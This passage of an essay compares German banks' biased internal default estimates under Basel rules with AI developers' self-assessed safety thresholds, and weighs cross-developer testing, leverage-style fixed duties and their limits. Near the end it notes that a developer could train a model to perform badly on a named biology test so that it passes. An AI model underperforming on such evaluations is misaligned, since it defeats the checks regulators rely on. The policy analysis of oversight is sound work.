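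Finally, the large banks mostly wanted the same thing. Citibank, J.P. Morgan, Deutsche Bank and Barclays all helped to draft the ISDA letter. They disagreed about some questions, such as whether operational risk needed its own capital charge, and their support for risk sensitivity had limits. Norman Nelson, the Clearing House's general counsel, said that banks were "eager to have something much more risk-sensitive," but that most of his members expected the plan to increase their capital, according to GlobalCapital's *Not So Fast, Banks Tell Basel On Risk Capital Plan*. AI developers, by contrast, disagreed about whether there should be a state law at all. OpenAI and Anthropic later supported compulsory audits, which suggests that they did not want only lighter rules.

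### How well did the banks' own estimates work?

Behn and colleagues had an unusually good way to test the banks' estimates. Of the 1,603 German banks in their data, 45 large ones adopted internal ratings after 2007. Supervisors approved the models gradually, so for several years the same bank had some loans whose capital requirement depended on its own estimates and others still under the old rule.

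Suppose a manufacturer has borrowed from two of these banks. Each bank must estimate the chance that the manufacturer will default within a year, and the estimate shouldn't depend on which bank makes it. A lower estimate reduces the capital the first bank needs, but the second bank is still waiting for approval, so its estimate has no effect on its capital.

Banks' estimates of the chance that a company would default were 22 to 29% lower, for the same company in the same year, when the estimates affected how much capital the banks had to hold. If a bank whose estimate didn't affect its capital put a company's chance of default at 0.38%, the median in the study, a bank whose estimate did would typically have put it at about 0.27 to 0.30%. At that level of risk, the lower estimates reduced required capital by 12.5 to 17.5%. In a rough calculation for all the loans under approved models, the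 researchers found that using actual default rates would have raised the banks' required capital by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

Honest mistakes could explain some of this. For example, if three banks estimate a company's chance of default at 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.6%, the most optimistic bank may offer the cheapest loan and win the business, so its low estimate is the one that enters the records. But the banks charged at least as much interest on the loans with low estimates, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk. The estimates were also furthest below actual default rates where a small reduction in the estimate saved the most capital. Most of the bias came from new loans. The banks didn't suddenly lower their estimates for existing customers once a model was approved, and supervisors would have noticed that more easily.

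The reform was meant to steer banks toward safer borrowers, but it also helped the biggest banks grow. Banks that used internal ratings increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks. The researchers didn't weigh the benefits of this lending against the downsides of holding less capital, so their results don't show that the reform did more harm than good.

The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) examined the separate question of whether banks agreed with one another. The Committee used supervisory data on more than 100 major banks and asked 32 international banks about the same set of borrowers. Most of the variation in average risk weights came from real differences in what the banks owned. Banks also largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but they disagreed about how risky those borrowers were. These disagreements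 could move an unusual bank's capital ratio by up to two percentage points either way from a benchmark of 10%, so two banks with equally risky loans could in principle have reported ratios of 8% and 12%. Most banks' ratios were much closer together.

The Committee thought that a shortage of defaults might partly explain the disagreement, which was widest for loans to governments, since these seldom default. It did not conclude that banks were cheating.

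Pinsent Masons reported that in 2016 the Committee proposed limits on banks' loan models and wanted to replace their operational risk models because these had "exacerbated variability" in the results. The IIF (2016) supported the goal of reducing variation but opposed the limits, warning in an 83-page letter that they would have a "material impact" on lending (Treasury & Risk, 2016). Behn and colleagues note that Basel III kept internal ratings but limited how far they could reduce a bank's required capital.

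Internal ratings for loans are a poor explanation for American banks' losses in 2008, because the American rules were still only proposals when JPMorgan Chase commented on them in March 2007. The German findings are about loans, so they don't show how well banks' trading models worked, which supervisors had allowed since 1996.

### What the banks' record implies for safety frameworks

If a company's own assessment determines how much a rule costs it, the assessment is likely to be too optimistic, even if officials check it. This part of the comparison probably holds for AI. A developer may have to delay a release worth billions of dollars if its tests find a dangerous capability, but it loses nothing in the short term if the results are reassuring.

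With Larkspur, though, the optimism may show up in the threshold rather than in the reported results. A German bank couldn't change the Committee's formula, so it could only skew its estimate. Larkspur also writes the rule for what happens after it gets its results, so it can report them honestly and still set a threshold that makes them irrelevant.

The German bias of 22 to 29% can't be used to measure how much AI developers underestimate catastrophic risk, because they mostly don't estimate its probability. Developers also have different incentives from banks, including the fear of being the company that caused a disaster.

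AI regulators would find such a bias harder to detect. Behn and colleagues could detect it because companies defaulted, several banks had rated the same borrower, and interest rates reflected the banks' real view of the risk. Supervisors had more difficulty because they checked the models one at a time and couldn't see the interest rates. An AI regulator can't wait for catastrophes, but it could copy the Committee's method and have several developers' safety teams test the same model. If OpenAI's team thought the model crossed a dangerous threshold and Google's team thought it was nowhere near, the regulator would know that at least one of them was wrong.

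The banks' results suggest that developers in such an exercise might agree that one model is more dangerous than another but disagree about whether either is dangerous enough to need special safeguards. That would be a serious problem for safety frameworks, because their thresholds depend on how dangerous a model is, not how it ranks against others. Even agreement wouldn't show that a verdict was right, since every team could make the same mistake.

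Touzet and colleagues describe how bank regulators supplement banks' internal models by making banks show they could survive a fixed scenario, such as a severe recession, whatever those models predict. Some regulators also use a leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets and ignores how risky the assets are. If a bank has $100 billion in assets and its own models imply it needs only $2 billion in capital, a 3% leverage ratio still requires $3 billion. JPMorgan Chase called the American ratio "misleading" in 2007 because it ignored risk, and warned that it could push banks toward riskier assets. That can happen, but a bank can't lower the requirement by being optimistic about its borrowers.

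A few fixed duties, such as reporting stolen model weights within 72 hours, could serve the same purpose in AI, because they would apply to Larkspur however high it set its threshold. But companies can adapt to fixed tests. Behn and colleagues doubt that official models would have solved the problem in Germany, because banks would have changed their behavior to suit those models too. Similarly, if the law named one biology test, a developer could train its model to do badly on that test without making it much safer.
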